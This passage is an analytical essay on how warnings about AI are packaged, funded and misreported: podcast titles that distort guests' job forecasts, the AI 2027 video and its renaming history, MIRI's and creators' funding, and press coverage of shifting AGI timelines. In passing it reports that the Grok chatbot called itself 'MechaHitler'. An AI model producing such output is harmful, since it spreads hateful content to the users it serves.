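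Bartlett also leaves things out to make episodes easier to understand. A young offender in a prison once told him that the "big words" made one episode impossible to follow. Bartlett now tries to serve the listener who knows least about the subject, and told the Los Angeles Times that this means fighting the urge to look intelligent.

### The critics and the show's reply

*From credibility to clickbait* (Lee, 2026) sets out the case against the show's increasingly alarming thumbnails and titles, drawing on Matt Lakajev, the founder of Seven Figure Creators. Lakajev argues that people notice danger before they have formed a thought, and that anyone who split-tests long enough will end up with "World War III or porn". He cites an episode with the geopolitical commentator Jiang Xueqin. Its packaging suggested that a third world war had begun, which, according to Lakajev, Jiang did not say in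 the interview.

Lakajev offers no test results and no count of how the thumbnails have changed. His prediction also assumes that the staff keep uploading more extreme versions, since a test can only choose among the titles they upload. But he makes a good point about watch time. He says the show places hooks throughout the episode to keep people watching, and if viewers stay for a revelation that never comes, their watch time will make a misleading title look like a good one.

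Lee's article includes no response from the show. The nearest thing to one came in January 2026, when several British celebrities criticised an episode about lonely men. The Tab's *All the celebs who have spoken out against Steven Bartlett* (2026) reported that a spokesperson told the Daily Mail the programme was about "inquiry, not endorsement" and that Bartlett does not adopt his guests' opinions. That is a fair description of a long interview, but it doesn't answer a complaint about titles and thumbnails, which are the responsibility of the show's own staff. The Tab also described a BBC investigation of 23 health episodes, which found that 15 contained an average of 14 harmful claims each and that the host challenged them little or not at all.

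Bartlett does not call himself a journalist, and he accepts that creators have lacked journalists' rigour. His show has had a full-time medical fact-checker for about a year and a half and puts corrections on screen. In a Financial Times interview republished by The Irish Times as *You’d be shocked how little time I spend on the internet* (2026), he said the aim is packaging that will "deliver reach" while being as accurate as possible. A medical fact-checker can do little about a forecast for 2030, which can't be verified yet, though anyone can compare an episode's title with what the guest said as soon as it is released.

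### The only five jobs

The Diary Of A CEO released its Roman Yampolskiy episode on 4 September 2025. The description opens with "WARNING" and says that AI could end humanity. The title leads with jobs and adds "Proof We're Living In a Simulation!" Going by the show's chapter headings, jobs, careers and unemployment take up about 13 of the 90 minutes, and the simulation nearly 12. Most of the rest is about whether AI will kill everyone and what anybody can do about it. Whoever wrote the title evidently thought that job loss would attract more people than extinction, although it isn't known whether the show tested this.

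Yampolskiy does not list five jobs in the interview. After giving the 99% figure, he adds that a job machines can do will not necessarily be automated. Technology can exist for years before people adopt it, as video phones did, so people may keep their jobs well after machines can do them.

Five days later Burleigh covered the interview for Fortune. In December a blog post, *The AI Safety Expert* (2025), summarised it for business readers. The claim about jobs varies both between these accounts and within them:

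| Where it appears | The claim about jobs |
|---|---|
| Episode title | Only five will remain in 2030 |
| Opening of the written description | AI "will" take 99% of them |
| Topic list in the same description | Five "might" be the only ones left |
| Yampolskiy in the interview | Machines will be able to do nearly all of them, but employers may not use the machines for some time |
| Photo caption in Burleigh's story | AI "will" take over 99% within five years |
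| Main text of Burleigh's story | Unemployment "could" reach 99% within five years |
| Blog summary | Yampolskiy identifies five categories that will stay mostly human through 2030 |

"Only 5 jobs" and "99%" are also different claims. If 99% of workers lost their jobs, the remaining 1% could still be spread over hundreds of occupations. The blog's writer presented a number from the title as the guest's finding and praised his academic rigour. Burleigh did not repeat the five-jobs claim and quoted Yampolskiy at length, but left out the passage about technology that exists and goes unused. Someone who read only the caption or the summary at the top of the story would see an unconditional forecast for 2030.

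Yampolskiy's actual claim is still extreme. Burleigh compared it with a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who thought AI might raise unemployment to as much as 20% over the same five years. The show took a prediction that was already alarming, removed its main qualification and added a number that Yampolskiy never gave.

In May 2026 the show reissued 37 minutes of the conversation as The Diary Of CEO's *Most Replayed Moment* (2026). The new title advertises predictions for the next 20 years and includes the question "Will It Really Take All Jobs?" It gives no number of jobs and does not mention 2030, and the notes refer to jobs that AI "might" replace. The same staff could evidently describe the same material more carefully. Without audience figures for both versions, nobody can tell whether the milder wording reduced the audience.

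### "In 24 Months"

Other episodes about AI have a deadline in the title. A debate about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, was released by May 2025 under a title that included "These Jobs Won't Exist In 24 Months!" The same sentence appeared in the title of The Diary Of CEO's *Creator of AI* (2025), an interview with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio from 18 December. Counting 24 months from each release, the deadline moved from May 2027 to December 2027.

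Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the methods behind modern AI, was less definite. In the remarks Fortune quoted, he expected AI to do more and more desk work "unless we hit a wall scientifically", but said companies take years to build it into the way they work, which is hard to reconcile with 24 months. He called the change a matter of time and gave no figure there, though he may have been more specific elsewhere in the 100-minute interview.

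Some people take such titles at face value. In *The rise of AI*, a discussion on an education site run by the computer maker Lenovo, one participant linked to the May debate and asked which jobs would be gone in two years and what would replace them. The participant invited different views of the future but took the two-year deadline as given.

### *AI 2027* as a video

On 9 July 2025, 80,000 Hours released *We're not ready for superintelligence*, a film-like retelling of *AI 2027*, on its new YouTube channel, AI in Context. The presenter, Floyd (2025), takes viewers through the scenario and then suggests what they can do. 80,000 Hours wrote in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) that it wanted "the broader public to enter the conversation".

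The team had hoped for 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December the video had 8.9 million, and it later passed 10 million. In a review of its first two videos, 80,000 Hours (2025) put the video's cost at about $160,000, including some 450 hours of staff time, and its total viewing time at 1.4 million hours, which works out at 11 cents an hour. The average view lasted about nine and a half minutes, or 29% of the video, so most views covered only the beginning of the story. The team thinks an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour reading its website. At the lowest value, the equivalent of one reading hour cost about $33.

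80,000 Hours used the same YouTube test that is open to every large channel. The team kept changing the title and thumbnail for weeks after release, which it called "crucial", and it prefers to launch on a Wednesday to leave working days for the changes. In its review, the team wrote that "grabby" words such as "dark reign" do not necessarily do better, and that a title need not hold something back from the viewer. This is one team's impression from two videos, but it counts against Lakajev's view that testing always leads to titles about World War III. The title *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* is alarming but has no date, although the scenario the video retells has one in its name.

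Much of the success of 80,000 Hours' first video probably came from its subject, *AI 2027*. The BBC World Service also made a video about *AI 2027*, which did unusually well by its standards, and another by the YouTuber Mithuna drew about eight times her normal audience. 80,000 Hours also credits the story format, the cinematic look and the presenter. Its newsletter, which goes to 500,000 people, helped the video at first, but the click-through rate rose afterwards, as YouTube showed the video to people who had never heard of the organisation. The second video, about the episode in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", cost slightly more and had 2.7 million views by December. People clicked on it more readily and watched a larger proportion of it, but they shared it less.

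About 97% of the viewers who rated the *AI 2027* video liked it. Commenters complained that it was speculative, spread fear, framed the future as a contest between America and China, and overstated what AI could do. A more serious objection, from people who know the field, is that the video tells a story without arguing for it. A viewer can reach the end without learning how much of the scenario rests on its authors' guesses. The written version covers this in expandable notes, which a video has no good place for.

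The two productions differ most in how their makers prepare the material they test. 80,000 Hours spends three or four weeks on a script, may collect more than 200 comments on one version of the edit, and has technical advisers approve the result before release. A weekly podcast of long conversations has no script to check. Its makers must summarise 90 minutes of talk in a dozen words, and they can choose the most surprising words.

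Creators may also have a reason to tone down their wording. Many believe that YouTube shows a video to fewer people if it refers openly to killing or suicide, so they bleep or avoid such words. 80,000 Hours has mixed evidence on this. Its second video won enough votes for one of YouTube's promotional rankings but did not appear there, though it still found a large audience.

### A documentary in cinemas

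*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* reached American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell directed it, and its producers include people behind Roher's Oscar-winning documentary *Navalny* and the hit comedy *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. In the film, Roher is about to become a father and tries to understand what the Rotten Tomatoes synopsis calls "all this AI insanity". The invented word in the title combines apocalypse and optimism, and the publicity gives AI's promise as much room as its danger. The cast is also mixed, with Yudkowsky appearing alongside Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run three of the companies building the technology, and Deborah Raji, a researcher known for exposing the present-day failures of AI systems.

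Most critics liked *The AI Doc* (2026). Apple TV lists its Rotten Tomatoes score as 86%, with 49 of 57 reviews favourable and an average rating of 7.4 out of 10. Common Sense, which advises parents on films, found it "alarming but thoughtful".

Few people saw *The AI Doc* in cinemas. According to The Numbers, it took $646,020 in its opening weekend at 786 cinemas, or about $820 at each, and roughly $1.27 million in all. Cinemas kept it for two weeks on average. Assuming a $12 ticket, about 106,000 people saw it. If they all stayed for the full 104 minutes, they watched for about 184,000 hours in total, roughly an eighth of the *AI 2027* video's viewing time by December 2025. Home viewers will have added to the film's audience since then. Price and effort could explain most of the difference, because people can start a video for free but have to buy a ticket and give up an evening to see a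 film in a cinema.

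## Who pays for warnings about AI, and who gains from them?

People who produce warnings about AI can gain sales and advertising income, donations and grants, reputation, or political influence, and most want more than one of these. Publishers and The Diary Of A CEO depend on sales and advertising, and cinema films depend on ticket sales. MIRI, 80,000 Hours and ControlAI, a British campaign group, depend on donors and hope to influence governments, voters or people choosing a career. 80,000 Hours let anyone watch its *AI 2027* video free. An academic such as Stuart Russell earns a salary regardless of book sales, so a popular book brings mainly reputation and politicians' attention.

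### MIRI's accounts

MIRI publishes enough about its finances to test the suspicion that people predict doom to make money from books. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, the year Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, which is within the range of $5.4 million to $7.7 million it spent each year from 2019 to 2024. For 2026 it planned to spend about $8 million, including $3.2 million on outreach, $2 million of it for staff.

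MIRI told donors that the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had earned, but gave neither figure. Before publication, the authors had said they would never "see a dime" unless it did dramatically better than they expected. If they earned $4 a copy (a figure invented here to give a sense of scale), the first two weeks of American print sales, fewer than 13,000 copies, would have brought in less than $52,000, which is less than MIRI spends in three days.

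In December 2025 MIRI had enough money for 15 months and wanted enough for 24, so it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 people gave $1.8 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, added $1.6 million in matching money, bringing the total to $3.4 million, or 57% of the target. More than half of the donors were new, though they gave only 38% of the money.

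MIRI received two larger gifts early in 2026, and its reserves roughly tripled. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Moskovitz's gift was more than five times the 350 donors' combined total, and more than MIRI spent in all of 2025.

MIRI cited the book's place on the bestseller list, its endorsements and the authors' interviews when it asked for donations, though nobody has shown that the book brought in this money. Donations can make up for a book's losses if the book persuades donors that an organisation is getting results.

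The timing suggests that MIRI did not turn to public warnings for the money. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 had made it financially secure before it changed course around 2022, and in 2025 it admitted that it did not know how many of its old funders would support the new work. But it now has a financial reason not to soften its message. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that when he was giving out grants for AI work, he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of a group with many Harvard graduates or a celebrity scientist. By his account, MIRI answered "moral clarity". If Yudkowsky and Soares came to believe that the chance of catastrophe was only 30%, saying so would make MIRI much more like the other groups applying for the same money.

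The mission itself is also an incentive, and for sincere people probably a stronger one than money. Somebody who thinks that everyone will die unless governments act may feel that a little exaggeration is justified. MIRI denies exaggerating, and repeats the book's statement that its central claim is not hyperbole. MIRI also wants to hire somebody to measure which arguments and kinds of communication work best. Any campaign would want to know that, but the most persuasive arguments may not be the soundest.

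### Paying other people to make videos

Campaigners can reach a large audience by paying other video creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and the first months of 2026. One video that ControlAI paid another creator to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, a popular science channel, got 1.8 million.

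The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, gives grants to creators. It planned to spend $100,000 a month and had funded 30 projects by April 2026. The scheme's web page, *Digital Media Accelerator*, suggests projects such as a series of explainer videos, a daily TikTok account or a newsletter about safety research. FLI prefers creators who already have a following and will cover the subject regularly. Since September 2026 it has given priority to videos about the industry's "race-to-replace", harmful incidents, and how people could lose control of advanced AI. Creators who think the danger is exaggerated can apply, but their work probably wouldn't match these priorities.

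The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, took on about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, including former climate campaigners and someone who had made videos about novels. At least 60% of what they published in that time had to be about AI's effects on society, which could mean jobs as well as catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mostly about work.

Sponsored creators do not always agree with their sponsors. Hank Green, who did the SciShow episode, told the reporter that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the other views seriously. His remark is some evidence that a sponsored creator can stay independent, but Green is famous and has other income. A new channel that depends on one grant is less free to disagree with its funder.

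### What a dollar buys

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare what different channels achieve with their money. They took as their model GiveWell, an organisation that ranks charities by how much good a dollar does. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

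Multiplying the first three terms gives the time that people spent watching. Abramovitch and Chen used creators' own data where they could get it, and otherwise assumed that the average viewer watches 33% of a video. The other terms are weights:

- Qa is the value of the audience. A random human being counts as 1, and an audience made up only of the American president might count as a billion.
- Qf is how well the video gets an important message across, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. If three minutes of a video are worth one minute of Miles, its Qf is one third.
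- Qm is how closely the message matches what the person doing the sum wants viewers to hear. It runs from 1 down to −1, for the exact opposite.

They then divided the result by the cost of the videos. To calculate the cost, they counted unpaid work at the creator's market rate and subtracted advertising and sponsorship income.

Abramovitch and Chen estimated that people had watched Miles's own channel for 31.6 million minutes. Miles had received about $300,000 in grants over three years, which suggested a cost of $100,000 a year, or $1 million over the life of the channel. That works out to about 32 minutes of viewing per dollar. They gave the channel a combined weight of 12, which raises the figure to about 379 adjusted minutes per dollar.

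They concluded that good channels produce between 150 and 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Channels that earn money did well, such as AI Species and the podcast Cognitive Revolution, and so did polished videos of five to thirty minutes. Long podcasts and very short clips did worse. For comparison, Abramovitch and Chen worked out the price of attention bought in other ways:

| Way of spending the money | Minutes per dollar |
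|---|---|
| Good AI safety channels, after weighting | 150–300 |
| Paying people the world's average wage to watch | 10 |
| Promoting existing videos on YouTube | 8 |
| A Super Bowl advertisement | 8, or 24 after weighting for an American audience |

The weights account for much of the gap between Miles's channel and YouTube advertising in this table. The channel is about four times as cheap before weighting and nearly fifty times as cheap after.

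The evidence for the weight of 12 is weak. Abramovitch asked around 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and everyone mentioned Miles. Three said they worked in the field because of his videos. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the study, Abramovitch said he had met most of the 50 at Mox, a venue in San Francisco, and at a local social evening, and acknowledged that this biased the sample. A commenter pointed out that Miles may come to mind first because he started first. Abramovitch and Chen gave Rational Animations, an animation channel, only 4 for its audience. With a total weight of 4, Miles's channel would have scored 126 adjusted minutes per dollar, below the range for a good channel.

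The same commenter runs The Inside View, which Abramovitch and Chen had given weights of 0.2 for YouTube and 0.1 for TikTok. Using the same definitions, the commenter arrived at 2.7 and 1.0, and also said they had understated the TikTok clips' viewing time by a factor of ten. Creators have an obvious interest in their own scores, but estimates made with the same formula still differed more than tenfold for the same videos, so small differences in the ranking mean very little. Abramovitch and Chen published their spreadsheet and invited readers to enter their own weights.

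The formula has no term for whether a video is true. If a donor overestimated the danger, a clear and vivid video that overstated it in the same way would get full marks, and a clear and accurate correction would get a negative score. Donors who followed the formula strictly would therefore pay creators to agree with them.

Chen also had an interest in the answer, which he declared at the start. His organisation, Manifund, helps fund AI safety videos and was considering running a fellowship for creators. Mox later advertised a paid three-month fellowship for twenty creators. It told applicants that a dollar spent on such videos yields about 120 viewer minutes, and called this an opportunity for "attention arbitrage".

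The study also recorded that Rational Animations had spent almost $4.4 million, more than all the other channels combined. At least $2.785 million came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker that Moskovitz funds. Cognitive Revolution had brought in about $500,000 over two years, mostly from sponsors, and could continue without donations.

### Disclosure, and the campaigns for AI

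Viewers can only take this money into account if they know about it. FLI requires the creators it funds to disclose its support in a way that suits their platform, which leaves them much choice about wording and prominence. YouTube's *A new, optional feature for paid promotion disclosure* introduced a label that creators could choose to show over the first few seconds of a video.

The most bitter dispute about disclosure concerns a campaign promoting AI. In spring 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that Build American AI, a non-profit, had been paying influencers on TikTok and Instagram. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarised the findings. In the first phase, influencers praised American AI in posts about family routines or personal productivity, and labelled some of the posts as paid. The campaign also paid for posts that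 presented Chinese AI as a danger. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) called the posts undisclosed advertising that "laundered" the industry's views through left-leaning influencers. The group campaigns against the big technology companies, so its language should be treated with some caution, but the basic complaint rests on Lorenz's reporting.

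Build American AI is a non-profit offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on American elections). Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the non-profit would spend millions of dollars on advertisements for federal regulation of AI in place of state laws. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* put Leading the Future's funds at $50 million or more. Its donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. By the end of 2025 the super PAC had given $500,000 to Build American AI, which described a mailing list built largely through paid advertisements as a grassroots movement.

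The other side also gets money from companies. Public First Action presents itself as fighting "Big Tech", but Transformer found that its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then valued at $380 billion.

FLI has spent far more on conventional advertising than on creators. Combs (2026), in *'Protect what's human'*, described its $8 million American campaign for regulation, a sum that would cover more than six years of creator grants at $100,000 a month. The narrators of two of its advertisements talk about children's friendships, first dates, creativity and the hands that built America. Neither passage of narration mentions extinction, although fear of losing control of AI is a large part of why FLI exists. Leading the Future also seems to prefer other subjects when it advertises to ordinary voters. The Texas Tribune (2026) described an advertisement by one of its affiliates for a Republican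 candidate in Texas, which praised a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology investment to "defeat China", but never explicitly mentioned AI.

Newspapers also have interests to declare. The Washington Post's report on payments to creators, which The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, includes a note that the Post has a content partnership with OpenAI.

### Prophecy and prestige

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci argues that an earlier generation of popular works on robotics, by Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and others, has the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalypses: the present world is full of suffering and limits, a great change is close, and the faithful will get new bodies and live for ever, in this case as software. He also argues that this story gave a technical field cultural authority, and that attention and funding followed.

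*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) reports that Kurzweil appeared in Rolling Stone and was the subject of a film that sold out at the Tribeca festival. Congress invited him to speak for a nanotechnology bill, which became law in 2003. Geraci credits advocacy by Kurzweil and others with doubling federal spending on nanotechnology research. Officials at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American science, ran conferences full of promises like Kurzweil's. In 2009 Kurzweil's Singularity University opened on a NASA site with money from Google. It used his books as textbooks, and more than 1,200 people applied for the first 40 places.

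This is good evidence that bold prophecy can attract attention, and weaker evidence that it attracts money. Nanotechnology had many other advocates, and the extra spending did not go to people who wrote popular books. Kurzweil was a well-known inventor before he began making prophecies. Geraci also found that many people at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, had never discussed these ideas, and wrote that most robotics research does not depend on them. Geraci (2018) noted in *Engineering Prophecies* that Kurzweil had become a director of engineering at Google, where his team worked on suggested replies to emails, while the warehouse-robot company that employed Moravec had gone bankrupt.

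Geraci also uses "apocalyptic" in an unusual sense that includes the promise of salvation. Moravec and Kurzweil made that promise, which gave their readers reason to want the machines sooner, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers to prevent them. If Geraci is right, a dramatic story about the future can make its author important, but that does not mean a story without salvation will bring money to the people building the machines.

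### Is doom an advertisement?

Some critics argue that talk of extinction advertises the AI companies' products, whatever the speaker intends. The argument depends on several premises, some much better supported than others.

Many of the people who warn about AI also build it. In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, Russell Johnson, a religion scholar at the University of Chicago, relays the case that Emily Bender and Alex Hanna make in *The AI Con*. Bender and Hanna point to the signatures on public statements about AI risk and name Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who both have AI ventures to finance.

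A warning that AI could kill everyone can hardly avoid making the product look powerful. According to *Who serves whom?*, a review from the Institute of Current World Affairs, the writer Cory Doctorow observes in his 2026 book on AI that even apocalyptic warnings make the companies' products look impressive. But such warnings may not help sell those products. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about machines that nobody has built, and a reader can believe them without wanting to pay for a chatbot.

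The impression of power must also bring in customers, investors or favorable laws. Doctorow argues that the companies' enormous valuations depend on investors believing that AI will remake the economy, and that the companies have been happy to tell stories that support this belief. This is plausible, but cheerful forecasts can persuade investors of the same thing without implying that a government ought to close the company. Nobody seems to have measured whether a warning of extinction raises investment or sales.

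Johnson's most striking example is a Super Bowl advertisement in which the actor Chris Hemsworth imagines Amazon's Alexa+ assistant killing him in several ways. Amazon clearly thought a joke about murderous AI would not put buyers off. But the joke works by making the fear look silly, so it is poor evidence that companies profit when people take the fear seriously.

Anthropic is a better example for the critics. Its founders promised to be more careful than their rivals, and its early investors included Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, both among the most influential donors to the AI safety movement. Concern about dangerous AI plausibly helped to finance a company that builds it. Johnson describes the reasoning that if somebody is going to build such AI, it had better be the right people, and those who reason this way believe they are the right people. But these investors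 were a few rich people who already worried about AI, so their example doesn't show that a frightening bestseller sells anything to the public.

The industry's behaviour is the best evidence against the general claim that warnings benefit AI companies. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump attack "doomers" for holding back American progress. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' poor opinion of the technology. Chris Lehane of OpenAI was among those who blamed doomers' rhetoric when somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home. Companies do not usually spend tens of millions of dollars opposing people who give them free publicity. A critic could answer that companies like investors to hear that AI is powerful but dislike politicians hearing calls to regulate it. That is possible, but then the warnings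 both help and harm the companies, and anyone making the claim needs a reason to think they help more.

Critics disagree about the motives of people who warn about AI. Bender and Hanna accept that some signatories are sincere but accuse others of running a con. They count Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, among those who use the supposed danger to raise money for their own research centres. MIRI's accounts show that it does raise money by warning of danger, but it has no AI product to promote and spends the money on trying to stop AI companies. Bender and Hanna also write that nearly all doomers think AI development is a net good. That does not describe Yudkowsky and Soares, who, according to Arc, want an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier AI research. Such a ban would force OpenAI and Anthropic to abandon the work their valuations depend on.

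The science writer Adam Becker makes a version of the argument that does not depend on anyone having bad motives. In the article that Johnson quotes, Becker writes that people who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as people who expect it to solve every problem, because both treat it as a kind of magic that will settle humanity's fate. Arc also relays an observation from the philosopher Émile Torres that gives this some support: Yudkowsky and Soares think a benevolent superintelligence might be feasible one day. But people who agree about what the technology could do can still hold opposite views about whether anyone should be allowed to build it, and the companies' interests depend heavily on which view prevails.

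*Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety* (2026), a review on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who had just finished a course on AI, rejects Doctorow's cynicism about the safety movement. The reviewer also wants the movement to spend much more on public relations and to recruit people like Doctorow as messengers.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee behind *AI 2027*, told the Post's reporter that safety advocates don't raise the alarm to help AI companies. He was more worried that many of them are "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. The advocates he describes don't need to exaggerate the danger to stay on good terms with the companies, because they can do so by asking for less than they think the danger requires.

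## Why do titles carry a year, and what happens as the year approaches?

A year in a title is short and easy to remember. It also seems more precise than a word like "soon", as if someone had calculated it, and readers know when they can check whether the author was right. The author can revise the forecast at any time but can't easily change a title that people already know.

A year in a title is alarming when it is close and the author attaches a catastrophe to it, as in *AI 2027*. Some other books name years that were decades away when they were published. *AI 2041* (2021), by the technology investor Kai-Fu Lee and the novelist Chen Qiufan, imagines life twenty years ahead in ten stories, many of them hopeful. The Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh named *2062* (2018) after the typical answer when he asked some 300 AI researchers when machines would be as capable as people. John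 Lennox, an Oxford mathematician and Christian writer, chose the title *2084* (2020) as an allusion to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He was not predicting anything for 2084, so events that year cannot prove him wrong.

### How *AI 2027* got its name

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post narrating the next five years of AI. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that anyone who missed the post's date might take it for a slightly garbled history of the period. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the post, which limited what he could publish. His promised sequel had to wait until he left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI's development.

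The team surveyed its members about what to call the sequel. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Discussion persuaded him that the title should be short and include "27". His third choice had no year in it, but the web address proposed for it was superintelligence2027.com. He later thought that only the third would have been better than the name they used.

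Readers disagreed about the title of "AI 2027". One pointed out that only about seven paragraphs of the scenario describe what superintelligence is like, while most of it concerns how soon powerful AI arrives and by what steps. Another thought no other name would have attracted as much attention. A third felt that the scenario somehow fed the hype around AI, but wasn't sure whether the title or the forecast was the problem.

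### Why the team kept 2027

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 when the team began drafting AI 2027 in January 2024, but it had moved to 2028 by publication in April 2025. Alexander told his newsletter's readers about the change at the launch, and explained that the team had kept 2027 in the title because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year and because changing it would be annoying.

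Eli Lifland, a champion forecaster who co-wrote AI 2027, said that moving a near-final draft to 2028 would have meant extensive rewriting. The team had written the scenario one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped that version and written another the same way. The team had also decided that the story should represent Kokotajlo's view, because it preferred one person's judgement to a compromise. Lifland's own median was 2031, but he thought 2027 plausible enough to go along with.

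Lifland also gave some weight to the argument that people should know how soon events could get out of hand. He said the team had not explicitly considered whether an early date would help the story spread. That may be true of the story's date, but the team did think about how the title would sound, since it wanted a short one with "27" in it.

Detailed stories also tend to give early dates because they leave out delays that are individually unlikely, as the team explained in a round-up of reactions to AI 2027. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening, and any of them would delay AI. A writer who always picks the likelier outcome leaves all three out. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 66%. Similarly, someone planning a project may list steps that add up to four months, and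 still sensibly promise the work in six to allow for delays.

Some readers still felt misled. One called the choice of the most likely year "a bit disingenuous" and asked why the team had not picked 2029 or 2030, which fell between its two main forecasters' medians. Lifland replied that any year was fair if the forecaster saw at least a 15% chance each of an earlier and a later arrival, provided the writers were open about it. The reader's stronger objection was that most people would find 2030 just as startling, and that if 2027 passes quietly, they may dismiss the team and ignore the warning.

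Another reader doubted that a later date would help. If AI obviously isn't a normal technology by the end of 2027, the reader argued, few people will hold the title against the team, and if AI does look normal, the title "AI 2029" would not have helped either. But many outcomes fall between those two, and in most of them a couple of extra years would have helped.

The team was more open about its uncertainty in some places than in others. It stressed several times in the scenario that nobody could be sure of the timing, but didn't add the front-page note about its mode and medians until more than seven months after publication.

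### How the forecasts moved

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, January 2026) gives a history of both men's median forecasts. They use "AGI" to mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every mental task. The last two rows draw on later updates.

| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
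| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | no record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024, drafting begins | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
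| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | about four years after Kokotajlo's |

The oldest figures are rough. The 2018 figure, for instance, is a guess based on the 30% chance Kokotajlo gave to human-level AI by 2040. But the table shows that his median has stayed between 2027 and 2030 since November 2020, while Lifland's moved 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025.

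Both men pushed their forecasts back during 2025, then moved them earlier in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made both AGI medians about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than they had expected. By August, Kokotajlo's median was within about a year of its value at publication.

The median and the mode can move in opposite directions. According to a reader's comment on the August update on the AI Futures Project blog, Kokotajlo's modal year had just moved from 2027 to 2028, and his probability of AGI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%. His median moved earlier over the same four months. A journalist could have accurately reported either that he now expected AGI sooner or that he no longer thought 2027 was the most likely year.

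The two men work together and see the same evidence, yet their medians remain about four years apart. When a reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out that they were not converging, one of the team admitted that this was "increasingly causing me angst". Their disagreement is a reason not to read much precision into a title with a single year.

### "Expert delays doomsday"

The AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model on the last day of 2025, and in January several newspapers presented it as a retreat. The Guardian's headline announced that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The team found three kinds of error in reports by the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror, the Washington Post and the business magazine Inc, though not every report contained all three:

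- Reporters implied that the team had been confident that AGI or a similar milestone would arrive in 2027.
- They compared the old modal year with a new median, or with the new model's output when every input was set to its median. This alone produces a delay even if nobody has changed their mind.
- They attributed the forecast shown by default on the model's website to Kokotajlo, when it used Lifland's estimates.

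tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, a Croatian retelling of the Guardian's story, shows how the message travelled. Its headline asks whether the AI apocalypse is being postponed. The text correctly notes that 2027 had been only the most likely year for AI to take over programming, but a subheading says that 2027 was supposed to be the year. It then gives the new dates as the early 2030s for programming and about 2034 for superintelligence.

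By October the claim had become simpler and less accurate. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. But 2027 was his old mode, the single year he thought most likely. The 2034 date seems to be the one the January reports gave for superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI, and it came from Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's median had actually moved from 2028 to December 2030, about two and a half years rather than seven. Two months before the article appeared, he had moved it back to November 2028.

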